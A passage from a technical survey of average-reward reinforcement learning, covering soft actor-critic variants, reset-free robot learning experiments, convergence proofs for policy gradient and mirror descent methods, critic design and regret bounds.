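TRPO and ATRPO discard their data after every update. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past transitions and reuses them many times, so it needs less experience. It also adds a reward bonus for randomness, so that the policy keeps exploring.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, adapted it to the average-reward objective. In terms of costs, their algorithm ASAC minimises the long-run average of

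c(s,a) + τ log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s))

where π₀ is a reference policy, usually one that chooses uniformly, and τ sets the strength of the bonus. Given the relative values Q of the current policy, the improved policy is

π′(a|s) proportional to π₀(a|s) · e^{−Q(s,a)/τ}

This update provably never makes the objective worse. The proof uses a version of the performance difference lemma that includes the bonus and writes the change in the objective as a sum over states. In every state, π′ gives the lowest expected value of Q plus the penalty for departing from π₀, so no term of the sum is positive, however much time the new policy spends in each state. The theorem therefore needs no trust region, but it needs exact relative values and a policy that can be adjusted freely in each state, neither of which a neural network provides.

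The Poisson equation determines Q only up to a constant, and an estimate can drift if nothing fixes that constant. To prevent this, ASAC subtracts the value of one chosen state and action from every estimate. It also sets the penalty for a fall at ten times a running average of the reward, since a fixed penalty of 100 may be too large or too small for a task with a different reward scale.

Adamczyk and colleagues compared ASAC with ATRPO and two other average-reward algorithms, APO and ARO-DDPG, on six simulated robots with 20 seeds each. ASAC learned fastest and reached the best final performance. The others did not meaningfully solve the task on Walker2d, Ant or the humanoid. ASAC also beat ordinary SAC on the robots where both were tested. SAC did badly on the swimming robot with the usual γ = 0.99 and succeeded only after careful tuning of γ. The comparison with ATRPO shows less about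 the objective, because ASAC also reuses old data and rewards randomness.

Farrahi and Mahmood made a smaller change to SAC. Their continuing version keeps a discount but subtracts a running average from every reward, and it treats the state after a fall as the next state. Once they had adjusted the rewards of the falling robots as they did for Hopper, it performed about as well as episodic SAC on all the tasks they tried. It was also less sensitive to γ, particularly near 1.

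### Taking the resets away

All the algorithms described so far had help after a fall. Wan and colleagues removed that help for five robots that they had chosen or altered to be able to recover. For instance, they widened the range of Ant's leg joints so that it could right itself. They ran each of four discounted algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) ten times, for 3 million steps per run.

The four algorithms did well only on the simplest tasks. All of them learned to push an object to a target. In the reaching task, TD3 and SAC usually learned decent policies, DDPG found a decent policy and then collapsed in half of its runs, and PPO's arm mostly missed the targets. On the swimmer, Ant and humanoid stand-up tasks, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in more than half of its runs.

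Comparing runs with and without rare random resets shows how much performance the algorithms lose without them. The table gives this loss as a share of each algorithm's margin over a random policy, calculated from the reported figures.

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 79% | 82% | 93% | 8% |
| Humanoid standing up | 26% | 32% | 67% | 11% |
| Ant, altered | 27% | 31% | 60% | 25% |
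| Reaching | below random | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Pushing | 2% | −1% | 0% | 0% |

SAC lost the most on the three harder tasks, although it was the best algorithm on robots that got help after falling. PPO lost the least, but a small loss doesn't mean good performance, since PPO lost 2 percent on the reaching task and still missed the targets.

A larger discount factor usually hurt performance. Moving from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 cut SAC's margin over a random policy by 56 percent on the standing task and 41 percent on Ant, although the margin became nearly eight times as large on the swimmer. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it ruined most of the algorithms on most tasks. *Reward Centering* had proposed subtracting an estimate of the average reward to fix both problems, and Wan and colleagues found that this completely removed the effect of the added constant. It also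 raised performance across their 15 simulated-robot tasks, by an average of 51 percent for DDPG, 22 for TD3, 158 for SAC and 9 for PPO. The SAC gain comes almost entirely from the swimmer, and its average over the other 14 tasks is 7 percent.

Even with centred rewards, no algorithm solved the three hard tasks. Subtracting the average reward helps the critic but doesn't get a robot out of a bad posture. Wan and colleagues leave open whether average-reward algorithms have the same trouble. The tests of ATRPO and ASAC don't answer that question, because those tests stood the robots up after falls.

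Exploration appears to be the main obstacle. Farrahi and Mahmood studied it on their robot arm, where SAC without regular resets tended to sit still. They removed the bonus for randomness and had the arm follow a critic with random weights. The arm kept moving and reached targets when the critic changed at every step, but it reached none in the second half of the run when the critic stayed fixed or learned normally. They explain that a critic that has settled on the data it already has stops pushing the policy to explore. Their remedy, which makes a stalled policy more random and normalises the critic's layers, also worked on further simulated tasks and on a real robot that used a camera.

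*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tested the same explanation by adding resets. A car had to rock its way out of a valley and was rewarded only for getting out. In the usual valley, the learner found the exit unaided and random resets gave no benefit. When the valley had a deep trap on one side, resets at an intermediate rate sped up learning, even though the learner's settings had been tuned for the case without resets. Each reset rate had 2,048 repetitions, far more than is usual in this field.

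### Learning to undo one's own work

A robot that can't rely on resets can learn to restore the starting position itself. Sharma and colleagues built the EARL benchmark around this idea in 2021, with manipulation and locomotion tasks that a robot has to practise repeatedly. EARL's continuing evaluation measures the rewards the agent collects during its long training run, which is close to the average-cost objective. Its deployment evaluation measures how well the learned policy performs the task from the usual initial states.

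A robot that leaves a closed door closed collects a high reward at every step but gets no practice at closing doors. A common baseline therefore alternates between a forward policy that does the task and a backward policy that returns the robot to the start. In 2024, *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* introduced a method that chooses when to switch during the run instead of following a fixed schedule. Over five seeds per task on the EARL benchmark, it learned fastest and had the best overall result of any reset-free method at the time.

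*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) calls EARL a boundary case because its protocols allow long autonomous stretches but still occasionally reset the system to its initial conditions. How these methods would learn without any resets remains an open question.

The newest experiments test this on large pretrained models. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A simulated arm had to put objects on plates and similar targets, with 80 steps per task and 16 tasks spread over four scenes. In the standard setup, the scene was reset before every task. In the others, it was reset only every 4 or 32 tasks, and each task in between started from the state the previous one had left.

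| Tasks between resets | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 4 | 37% | 25% |
| 32 | 0% | 2% |

The figures are the shares of single tasks that the trained models completed. One cause was the pretraining data, in which the arm nearly always starts from the same pose. Returning the arm to that pose between tasks, which needs no human help, raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with a reset every 4 tasks and by 10 with one every 32. The other cause was that objects drifted apart until some fell off the table or moved out of reach. After that, every attempt failed and the model learned nothing from it.

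Wu and colleagues then varied when they reset the scene. Resetting every 4 tasks early in training and every 32 later raised SpatialVLA's success from 14 to 40 percent. Checking the scene after each task and resetting it only when an object was out of reach raised it to 64 percent, almost the level of full episodic training. This rule also did best when every method was given 1,000 resets. Training the model to put the objects back itself was no better than doing nothing special, because that skill was as hard to learn as the original task, and the robot could still knock an object off the table while practising it.

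No policy can make the arm retrieve an object from the floor, so a dropped object is a trap of the kind that makes a problem multichain. A reset puts the object back, which no amount of exploration can do. Models trained with a reset only every 4 tasks, and so in messier conditions, coped better with unfamiliar layouts and long sequences of tasks than models that had always started from a tidy table.

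## Convergence to the best policy

Proofs, unlike experiments on robots, can settle whether a method is certain to find the best policy, but they apply to a simpler setting. In this setting, the numbers of states and actions are finite, every policy is ergodic, and the learner stores its policy as a table, so it can change the action probabilities in each state separately. The learner also has the exact gradient, or a critic whose error stays below a known limit. The remaining difficulty is that ρ is not convex, so a gradient method might stop at a policy that no small change improves but that is still far from the best.

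### Why descent doesn't stop too early

The earlier generator shows how this can happen. Running it costs 0.75 if it was off at the previous step and saves 0.25 if it was on. If the policy runs it with the same probability p in both cases, the average cost is p(0.75 − p). Gradient descent from any p below 0.375 ends at p = 0, where the average cost is 0, even though always running the generator would save 0.25 per step.

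A table allows two probabilities: p if the generator was off and q if it was on. The average cost becomes

ρ = p(0.75 − q)/(p + 1 − q)

If p = 0, a generator that is off stays off, so the derivative with respect to q is zero and descent is stuck as before. But if p must be at least 0.01, a higher q always lowers the average cost, so descent raises q to 1 and the average cost falls to −0.25, the lowest possible.

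The general argument compares the current policy π with a best policy π*. Let g(s) be the most that a different choice in s, for a single step, could save:

g(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q_π(s,a) − minₐ Q_π(s,a)

This is never negative. Let d* be the best policy's long-run shares of time. The performance difference lemma then gives

ρ(π) − ρ(π*) ≤ Σₛ d*(s) g(s) ≤ χ · Σₛ d(s) g(s)

where χ is the distribution mismatch, the largest ratio d*(s)/d(s) over all states. The derivative of ρ with respect to π(a|s) is d(s)Q_π(s,a), so the last sum is the saving we would predict by extrapolating the gradient to a policy that takes the cheapest action in every state. If the gradient predicts no saving, the gap to the best policy is zero. Descent can therefore stop only at a best policy. Optimisation theorists call an inequality of this kind gradient domination, and ergodicity makes it useful by keeping every d(s)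 above zero and χ finite.

For the generator at p = 0.01 and q = 0, the gradient predicts a saving of only 0.00255. The generator is on for 1 step in 101, while under the best policy it is always on, so χ = 101. Multiplying the predicted saving by χ gives 0.257, which is exactly the gap. The argument requires that the policy can be changed separately in each state. With a single p for both states, raising the probability of running the generator when it is on also raises that probability when the generator is off, where running is expensive.

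### What the discount contributed

The discounted theory uses the same inequality, but other parts of its proof, including smoothness, fail without the discount. A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and a step size below 1/L then guarantees that a gradient step doesn't overshoot. With |A| actions, the discounted cost is smooth with constant 2γ|A|/(1−γ)³. Kumar, Murthy and colleagues (2025) show in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient in Average Reward MDPs* that this constant grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying the cost by 1 − γ, to put it on the scale of the average, doesn't prevent this, because it still leaves (1−γ)² in the denominator.

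The convergence rate has the same problem. With |S| states, the standard bound on the gap after k updates is

256 |S||A| / (k(1−γ)⁵)

times the square of a mismatch that is at least 1. Rescaling removes one of the five powers. For the machine, with two states and two actions, the rescaled bound at γ = 0.99 stays above 1 until k reaches about 100 billion. No gap between two average costs can exceed 1 there, so until then the bound is empty. At γ = 0.999 it takes 10,000 times as long.

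The proof for discounted cost also accounts for how fast the value function changes with the policy. Relative values are defined only up to an additive constant, so their rate of change is not well defined until that constant is fixed.

The discounted proof keeps χ small by using a starting distribution that covers every state. This does not work for the long-run average, which gives the starting distribution no weight.

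### Projected gradient descent

Kumar and colleagues prove convergence without a discount for the simplest update. It moves the table of probabilities against the gradient and then replaces the result by the nearest valid table:

π_{k+1} = Proj(π_k − η∇ρ(π_k))

To fix the constant in h, they make the relative values sum to zero. The matrix Φ = I − 11ᵀ/n does this for n states by subtracting the plain average, and the relative values become

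h = (I − ΦP)⁻¹Φc

The inverse exists because Φ sends constant vectors to zero. This turns the eigenvalue 1 of P, which made I − P impossible to invert, into an eigenvalue 0 of ΦP, and leaves all the others below 1 in absolute value. For the original machine,

(I − ΦP)⁻¹ = [[1.75, −0.75], [−0.75, 1.75]]

and multiplying by Φc = (−0.5, 0.5) gives (−1.25, 1.25), as before.

The largest row sum of absolute values in this inverse takes the place of 1/(1−γ). It is 2.5 on the original machine and 250 on the slow one. C_m is the largest value of this sum over all policies. Kumar and colleagues show that ρ is smooth, with a constant L that is at most a fixed multiple of |A|C_m³. Earlier analyses of learning algorithms, such as Bai and colleagues' analysis of PPGAE, assumed smoothness without proving it.

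The third power is pessimistic. If costs depend only on the state, differentiating ∇ρ = d(∇P)Zc again along a straight line between two policies gives 2d(∇P)Z(∇P)Zc, which contains Z only twice. This second derivative is 3.1 on the original machine and 31,250 on the slow one, which is 100² times as large.

The rate follows from smoothness and gradient domination. Suppose an update moves the policy by a distance m. Smoothness implies that the average cost falls by at least Lm²/2, and that the saving the gradient predicts at the new policy is at most 4√|S|·Lm. Gradient domination bounds the remaining gap by C times that saving, where C is the largest χ over all policies. Eliminating m gives

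fall in average cost ≥ (remaining gap)² / (32C²|S|L)

A gap that shrinks by a multiple of its own square falls like 1/k. The published theorem states this as

gap after k updates ≤ 1/(1/gap₀ + νk)

where gap₀ is the initial gap and ν is close to 1/(32C²|S|L) when that number is small. The first version, which Kumar and colleagues released in 2024, had a different constant and no factor |S|.

The published theorem's further claim, that the method converges exponentially on "simple" problems (those with a very small L), can't be right as stated. We can make L as small as we like by multiplying every cost by the same small positive number. With step size 1/(2L), the method then goes through exactly the same policies as before, so its relative speed of convergence can't depend on the size of L alone.

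The step size limits how fast the method converges. Suppose the slow machine's operator has to repair with a probability b of at least 0.003. The curvature is highest at b = 0.003, so the safe constant step is 1/31,250. The first update raises b from 0.003 to 0.005. Later updates are smaller because the gradient shrinks as b rises, and b takes about ten million updates to reach 1. However, the average cost falls from 0.25 to about 0.02 in the first 1,000 updates.

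In simulations by Kumar and colleagues, the method converged at different speeds on problems of the same size. Among problems with 16 states and 16 actions, it converged more slowly when the rewards varied more or when the actions had a larger effect on the transitions.

### Mirror descent and the natural gradient

The gradient in state s contains the factor d(s), so projected descent barely changes the policy in states that the run rarely visits. Policy mirror descent cancels this factor by weighting the distance between policies by d(s) as well. The problem then splits into a separate one for each state:

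π_{t+1}(·|s) = the distribution p that minimises η_t Σₐ p(a)Q_t(s,a) + D(p, π_t(·|s))

Here Q_t contains the relative values of the current policy, and D is a measure of distance from a family called Bregman divergences. If D is half the squared Euclidean distance, the update is a projection without the factor d(s). If D is the KL divergence, it becomes

π_{t+1}(a|s) proportional to π_t(a|s) · e^{−η_t Q_t(s,a)}

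which researchers also call the natural policy gradient.

With exact relative values, the update never raises the expected Q_t in any state, whatever the step size, so by the performance difference lemma the average cost can't rise. As η_t grows, the update approaches policy iteration, which picks the action with the lowest Q_t in each state. On the slow machine, waiting costs 250 more than repairing, so one update with η = 1 multiplies the odds of repairing by e²⁵⁰ and effectively reaches the best policy.

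Arda and Eryilmaz credit Murthy and Srikant (2023) with showing that, for this family, the gap to the best policy falls like 1/T after T natural gradient updates. In October 2026, Arda and Eryilmaz reported a linear rate, meaning that each update multiplies a bound on the gap by a fixed factor below 1.

Let Δ_t be the gap after t updates, and D_t the distance from the best policy to π_t, averaged over states with weights d*. A general property of mirror descent is that, in every state,

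η_t Σₐ (π_{t+1}(a|s) − π*(a|s)) Q_t(s,a) ≤ D(π*, π_t) − D(π*, π_{t+1})

Now average over states with weights d*. The right side becomes D_t − D_{t+1}. On the left, split the change from π* to π_{t+1} at π_t. By the performance difference lemma, the part from π* to π_t averages to Δ_t. The part from π_t to π_{t+1} is never positive in any state. With weights d_{t+1} it would average to Δ_{t+1} − Δ_t, and with weights d* it can be at most χ̄ times as large in absolute value, where χ̄ bounds the mismatch of every policy the algorithm visits. Therefore

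η_t (Δ_t − χ̄(Δ_t − Δ_{t+1})) ≤ D_t − D_{t+1}

and dividing by η_t χ̄ gives the one-step recursion

Δ_{t+1} + D_{t+1}/(η_t χ̄) ≤ (1 − 1/χ̄)Δ_t + D_t/(η_t χ̄)

The gap has a shrinking factor in front of it, but the distance D_t does not. Growing step sizes supply one. If each step size is at least χ̄/(χ̄ − 1) times the previous one, the whole left-hand quantity shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/χ̄ at every update, so

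Δ_t ≤ (1 − 1/χ̄)ᵗ · (Δ₀ + D₀/(η₋₁χ̄))

where η₋₁ is a number that makes the first step size obey the same growth rule. The learner doesn't need to know χ̄. If it doubles the step size every time, the theorem holds with the larger of 2 and χ̄. With a constant step size η, summing the recursion gives the slower bound (D₀/η + (χ̄ − 1)Δ₀)/T.

On the original machine, the best policy spends 10/11 of its time in W and the policy with b = 0.3 spends 3/4 of its time there, so χ is 1.21. KL updates with doubling step sizes give the following results.

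| Update | Step size | Repair probability | Gap to the best average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 0.300 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.978 | 0.0019 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.9994 | 0.00005 |

The theorem guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.034 after three updates. The actual gap shrinks faster and faster. Arda and Eryilmaz prove that this happens in general for KL updates whose step sizes grow without limit. Once the policy is close to the best, the relative values clearly separate good actions from bad ones, and each update cuts the probability of the bad ones by a growing factor.

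### A corridor where the guarantee is almost empty

The rate depends on χ̄, which can be enormous even in a small problem. Suppose a walker moves along a corridor of ten cells. Each attempt to move left or right succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the walker the opposite way. A move into an end wall leaves the walker in place. Every step costs 1, except in the rightmost cell, where it costs 0. Every policy is ergodic.

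The current policy always tries to move left. Each cell then gets a ninth of the time of its left neighbour, and the walker is in the rightmost cell for one step in 436 million. The average cost is almost exactly 1. The best policy always tries to move right, spends eight ninths of its time in the rightmost cell and has an average cost of 0.11. The ratio of the two shares in that cell is

χ = 9⁹ = 387,420,489

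With this χ̄, the linear rate's bound on the gap halves after 269 million updates and falls to 1 percent of its starting value after 1.8 billion. The bound for projected descent contains χ̄², which is about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. Kumar and colleagues describe the constant C as proportional to the number of states, but here each extra cell multiplies C by nine.

A discounted problem with a uniform random start would have given a far better guarantee. Each cell would keep a share of at least (1 − γ)/10, so the mismatch would be at most 10/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.99. The convergence bound would then halve every 69 or 693 updates, respectively. Discounting would not change the answer, because always moving right is the best policy at any γ above 0. But the learner must be able to start in a random cell. Arda and Eryilmaz show that the average-cost problem has a similar limit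 on the mismatch if the system itself provides random restarts. If every step has a 1 percent chance of sending the walker to a random cell, χ̄ is also at most 1,000.

With exact relative values, the corridor is much easier than the guarantee suggests. Moving right has the lower Q in every cell, even under the policy that always moves left, so one update of policy iteration finds the best policy. Projected descent is harder to use here because its gradient is nearly zero. In every cell, the difference in Q between the two actions, weighted by the share of time spent there, is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ or less.

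A learner that has to estimate these values from its own run faces this difficulty. In the leftmost cell, where the walker spends 89 percent of its time, the two actions differ in relative value by 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Until the walker reaches the rightmost cell, every step costs 1 and the run gives no evidence that either direction is better.

In other problems the rate is accurate. For any χ̄ above 1 and any number of updates T, Arda and Eryilmaz construct a problem in which exact mirror descent has a gap of at least half of (1 − 1/χ̄)ᵗΔ₀ at every update t up to T, whatever the divergence and the step sizes. In their example, based on a construction for discounted problems by Johnson and colleagues, the learner can walk back along a chain to a zero-cost state or stop on the way at a tuned cost. The learner comes to prefer walking back from a state only after it has adopted that choice in the next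 state on the way back, so the right decision spreads by at most one state per update. Kumar and colleagues had left open whether the mismatch constant was avoidable, and this example shows that it is unavoidable in guarantees of this form.

The worst mismatch usually matters only early in learning. As the policy approaches a unique best policy, χ approaches 1. Arda and Eryilmaz measured the mismatch in random problems, a queue with access control, a 5 × 5 grid and a car rental problem, with 80 runs of each. Within roughly 20 to 40 updates, the median mismatch fell to between a tenth and a thousandth of its bound.

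A different analysis avoids χ entirely. Lazić, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration*, treat the update in each state as a separate online learning problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose costs change over time. The performance difference lemma weights these problems by d*, which is the same at every update, so the proof never has to convert one set of weights into another. With exact relative values, this argument bounds the average gap over K updates by

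Q_max · √(log|A| / (2K))

where Q_max is the largest difference in relative value between two actions in the same state.

The drawback is a slower rate and a constant that can also be large. In the corridor, a policy that moves left in the left half and right in the right half keeps the walker in one half for a very long time, and in the middle cells the values of the two actions differ by about 29,000. If the algorithm has to allow for such policies, the bound guarantees an average gap of 0.1 only after about 30 billion updates, which is worse than the guarantee with χ̄.

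### When the relative values are estimates

If a critic estimates every Q_t(s,a) with an error of at most ε_Q, the bound on the gap still shrinks at the linear rate, but only down to a floor of 2(χ̄ + 1)ε_Q. This floor is 4.4 times ε_Q on the original machine and 775 million times ε_Q in the corridor. Arda and Eryilmaz point out that increasing the step sizes does not raise the floor. A larger step adds more noise in stochastic gradient descent, but here it only makes the policy favor more strongly the actions that the critic currently ranks highest.

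They also design a critic and count the samples it needs, assuming a simulator that generates a next state for any state and action. For each state, the critic runs the policy many times and adds up the costs minus an estimate of ρ. If that estimate were the plain average of the same costs, every sum would be exactly zero, so they estimate ρ from only the later part of each run, after the chain has had time to mix. To evaluate an action, the critic samples next states and looks up their relative values, so it doesn't need new long runs for every action.

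With this critic, the number of simulated transitions needed to bring the gap below ε is, up to logarithmic factors,

(|S| t_mix³ + |S||A| t_mix²) · χ̄³/ε²

where t_mix is the largest mixing time over all policies. Li, Wu and Lan (2022), in *Stochastic first-order methods for average-reward Markov decision processes*, had obtained |S||A|t_mix³/ε² with a similar simulator. Their updates use constant step sizes, and the gap falls only like 1/√T unless the objective includes a regularising term, such as a penalty for departing from a reference policy. With 100 actions and a mixing time of 100 steps, the new factor in front of χ̄³/ε² is 50 times smaller than the old one. But the new bound has an extra χ̄³, which in the corridor is about 6 × 10²⁵. The improvement in t_mix is therefore useful only where the mismatch is moderate.

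The machine example shows where the third power of the mixing time comes from. A broken machine's relative value exceeds a working one's by 1/(a + b). Suppose the operator knows a and estimates b by watching what happens after broken steps. On the original machine the difference is 2.5, and about 8 observations are enough to estimate it with a standard error of 1. On the slow machine the difference is 250, and the same standard error requires estimating a + b = 0.004 to within 0.000016, which takes about 12 million observations. Slowing the machine by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies the number of observations needed by about a million.

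Evaluating actions that the policy doesn't take requires fewer samples. Once the critic has estimated the relative values of the states, it only needs samples of the next state. The relative values of the possible next states differ by at most a multiple of t_mix, so a number of samples proportional to t_mix²/ε_Q² is enough.

Arda and Eryilmaz prove that no critic can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Any method that estimates all relative values to within ε_Q needs at least a constant times

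(|S| t_mix³ + |S||A| t_mix²)/ε_Q²

transitions from the simulator. Their hard examples contain pairs of transition probabilities so close together that fewer samples can't reliably distinguish them, although the resulting relative values differ by more than ε_Q.

This lower bound applies to estimating relative values, not to finding a good policy. Arda and Eryilmaz note that a planning method by Wang and colleagues, which learns a model of the system instead of evaluating a series of policies, needs only about |S||A|t_mix/ε² samples to find one. A policy gradient method with a uniformly accurate critic therefore uses samples to learn information that isn't strictly necessary for finding a good policy.

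In large problems, the critic can instead represent relative values as a weighted sum of d features of each state and action, where d is a number and not the stationary distribution. Arda and Eryilmaz give a critic of this kind that learns from a single unbroken run. Like the block methods for estimating gradients, it leaves a gap of about one mixing time between measurements. The main term in its sample count is d·t_mix³/ε_stat², where ε_stat is the allowed statistical error, and they prove a matching lower bound. The total sample count, including the policy updates, also grows with t_mix³, whereas the comparable guarantee of Li and colleagues grows with t_mix⁵.

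The single-run guarantee has its own mismatch conditions, which bound how much more often the next policy and the best policy visit each state-action pair than the current policy does. Forcing the learner to try every action with some minimum probability makes these bounds finite, but the resulting policy is slightly worse than the best one. The bounds can still be large, because how often the learner visits a state depends on its policy. In the corridor, a walker that tries each direction at least 1 percent of the time but otherwise moves left reaches the rightmost cell only about once in 200 million steps.

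## Learning while the run continues: regret and sample guarantees

The guarantees in the previous section are stated in numbers of updates, and most of them assume the relative values are known. During a run, the learner has to estimate these values while it incurs costs and its policy keeps changing. Each new policy also starts in the state where the old one stopped. On the slow machine, raising the repair probability from 0.003 to 0.004 lowers the average cost from 0.25 to 0.2. But the new policy starts with a machine that is broken with probability 0.25, and the gap between the expected cost and 0.2 shrinks by only 0.5 percent per step. By the time the expected cost has settled, the total cost is 10 higher than the new average alone would predict.

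### Regret

The regret of a run of T steps is its total cost minus what the best policy's average cost ρ* would have given:

Reg_T = (c₀ − ρ*) + (c₁ − ρ*) + … + (c_{T−1} − ρ*)

A learner that always repairs the original machine with probability 0.3 has a regret of 0.159 per step, so its total regret grows in proportion to T. If total regret grows more slowly than T, the run's average cost approaches ρ*.

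Some regret is unavoidable. To tell apart two policies whose average costs differ by x, a learner needs roughly 1/x² steps, so after T steps it can still confuse policies that differ by about 1/√T. Over T steps, that difference adds up to a regret of about √T. Wei and colleagues quote a lower bound by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, who showed that for any algorithm, there are problems with S states and A actions on which the regret is at least a constant times √(DSAT). D is the diameter, the largest expected time to get from one state to another under the policy that makes the trip fastest. For the machine, D is 10, the mean time until a working machine breaks.

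Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal (2023), in *Regret Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithm*, split the regret into two parts. Suppose the learner changes its policy only after every H steps. Let πₖ be the policy in epoch k, hₖ its relative values, and sₖ the state in which the epoch begins. By the Poisson equation, the expected excess of a step's cost over ρ(πₖ) is the drop in hₖ from one state to the next, so these drops cancel within an epoch except at its ends:

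E[Reg_T] = H Σₖ (ρ(πₖ) − ρ*) + E Σₖ (hₖ(sₖ) − hₖ(sₖ₊₁))

The first sum compares long-run averages. The second adds hₖ at the state where each policy starts and subtracts hₖ at the state where it ends. Since the end state sₖ₊₁ is also the first state of the next epoch, the second sum reduces to a jump, hₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) − hₖ(sₖ₊₁), at each change of policy, plus one term for the start of the run and one for its end.

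Regret therefore includes the cost of getting out of bad states. Suppose a state costs 1 per step, every other state costs nothing, and a run takes 1,000 steps on average to leave it. A learner that enters this state once to see what an action does adds about 1,000 to its regret. With a reset every 100 steps, the same experiment would add at most 100. If the learner can never get out, its regret grows in proportion to T, which is why Wei and colleagues call the weakly communicating condition necessary for low regret.

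### A critic for the average cost

The critic has to learn the relative values from the same run. It keeps an estimate ρ̃ of the average cost and a table or network v of relative values. After a step from S to S′ at cost c, it computes the temporal difference error from the multi-level method,

δ = c − ρ̃ + v(S′) − v(S)

and corrects both estimates, using small step sizes σ and σ′:

v(S) ← v(S) + σδ

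ρ̃ ← ρ̃ + σ′(c − ρ̃)

If ρ̃ and v are exact, the Poisson equation implies that δ has mean zero in every state, so the estimates do not change on average.

Like the Poisson equation, this update determines v only up to a constant, because δ depends on v only through the difference v(S′) − v(S). The overall level of v can therefore drift. If ρ̃ stays at 0.2 on the original machine instead of the correct value, 0.25, then with σ = 0.1 both entries of v eventually climb by 0.0025 per step without limit, and the difference between them settles at 2.33 instead of 2.5. Even with the right ρ̃, random errors make the level wander.

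Let e(s) be the error in v(s). When ρ̃ is right, the strength with which the average update pulls the error towards zero is

½ Σ_{s,s′} d(s) P(s,s′) (e(s) − e(s′))²

This is zero if the error is the same in every state, and for an irreducible chain it is positive otherwise. The critic therefore converges once we remove the constant direction, either by fixing v at 0 in a chosen state or by subtracting the value of a reference state, as ASAC does. If the critic represents v as a weighted sum of features, another option is to use features that no weights can combine into a nonzero constant.

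With v(W) fixed at 0, the machine's critic has only v(B) to learn. For σ = 0.1, the expected error in v(B) halves every 92 steps on the original machine and every 9,200 on the slow one. An error of 0.01 in ρ̃ shifts v(B) by 0.033 on the original machine and by 3.3 on the slow one, so the estimate of the average cost has to be much more accurate when the system mixes slowly.

### Moving the policy more slowly than the critic

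If the policy changes while the critic is still learning, the critic is always estimating the values of an out-of-date policy. Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis gave the classical answer in *Actor-Critic Algorithms* (1999). The actor and the critic both learn at every step, but the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's goes to zero. With step sizes of t^(−0.9) for the actor and t^(−0.6) for the critic, the actor's is about 63 times smaller after a million steps. The policy then hardly changes while the critic settles, so the critic learns almost as if the policy were fixed.

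Konda and Tsitsiklis also showed that the critic doesn't need to represent all the relative values. The gradient depends on Q only through its products with the scores ∇log π, so a critic that uses the scores as features captures the part of Q that affects the gradient. For one version of their critic, they proved that the gradient of the average cost comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again with probability 1.

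A theorem of this kind doesn't establish how long the run has to be. The separation also has to be wide enough for the slowest chain the policy can produce. Patel and colleagues note that most analyses of ordinary actor-critic methods assume a common bound on how slowly the chains of all policies mix, which limits the systems to which the theorem applies. Regret bounds require more, because they count the cost of every step. Most of the algorithms behind them hold the policy fixed for an epoch instead of changing it slightly at each step.

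### From T^(3/4) to √T

The first regret bounds were for policies stored as tables of action probabilities. Wei and colleagues proved a bound of order √T for ergodic problems, using a separate online learning algorithm in each state. Large problems need a policy with far fewer parameters than states, such as a neural network. Bai and colleagues gave the first regret bound for general policies of this kind.

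Their algorithm, PPGAE, estimates Q from separated blocks, as described earlier. Each epoch's length is proportional to √T, so the squared error of its gradient estimate shrinks like 1/√T and the error itself like T^(−1/4). This error limits the average gap to the best policy, which is also of order T^(−1/4), and multiplying by T steps gives a regret of order T^(3/4). The policy changes only about √T times, which adds at most order T^(1/4) to the regret.

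Ignoring constants, average regret falls to 0.01 per step after 100 million steps if total regret grows as T^(3/4), after 100,000 steps if it grows as T^(3/5), and after 10,000 steps if it grows as √T.

Ganesh, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Approaches for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, reached both better rates by using short epochs and reusing old gradient estimates. Their epoch length grows only with the square of log T. With the figures used earlier for the original machine (t_hit = 4 and t_mix = 3), a run of ten billion steps has room for about 13,000 of these epochs, whereas a single PPGAE epoch would be longer than the whole run. A single short epoch gives a noisy gradient, so the learner keeps a running average of its estimates, but the old estimates in that average were made for earlier policies.

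Suppose the running average is exactly right at b = 0.3, where the gradient is −0.625, and b then moves to 0.31, where it is −0.595. If a new, exact estimate gets a weight of 0.1, the running average becomes −0.622, which is still close to the old value. The first algorithm of Ganesh and colleagues uses a method called implicit gradient transport, which measures the new gradient further along in the direction of the last update:

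θ̃ₖ = θₖ + ((1 − η)/η)(θₖ − θₖ₋₁)

where η is the weight of the new estimate. Here that means b = 0.31 + 9 · 0.01 = 0.4, where the gradient is −0.4. The running average becomes −0.6025, and the error falls by almost three quarters. If the gradient were a linear function of θ, the correction would be exact.

On an unbroken run, the learner has to operate the real system under the extrapolated policy and incurs that policy's cost. With the step sizes of Ganesh and colleagues, the distance between θ̃ₖ and θₖ shrinks only like k^(−1/5). The average cost is flat near a good policy, so the extra cost per step is roughly the square of this distance, k^(−2/5). The gap after k updates is of the same order, and summing over the run gives a regret of order T^(3/5).

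Their second algorithm corrects the old average by adding an estimate of how much the gradient has changed. The gradient's change from θₖ₋₁ to θₖ is the integral of the second derivatives along the line between them. The learner therefore picks a random point on that line, runs the policy there for an epoch, and multiplies the estimated matrix of second derivatives by θₖ − θₖ₋₁. In the example, the expected correction is 0.030, which moves −0.625 to exactly −0.595. The algorithm computes this product without storing the matrix, so it uses about as much memory as a first-order method. The gap now falls like 1/√k, and the regret is of order √T, which matches the lower bound in its dependence on T.

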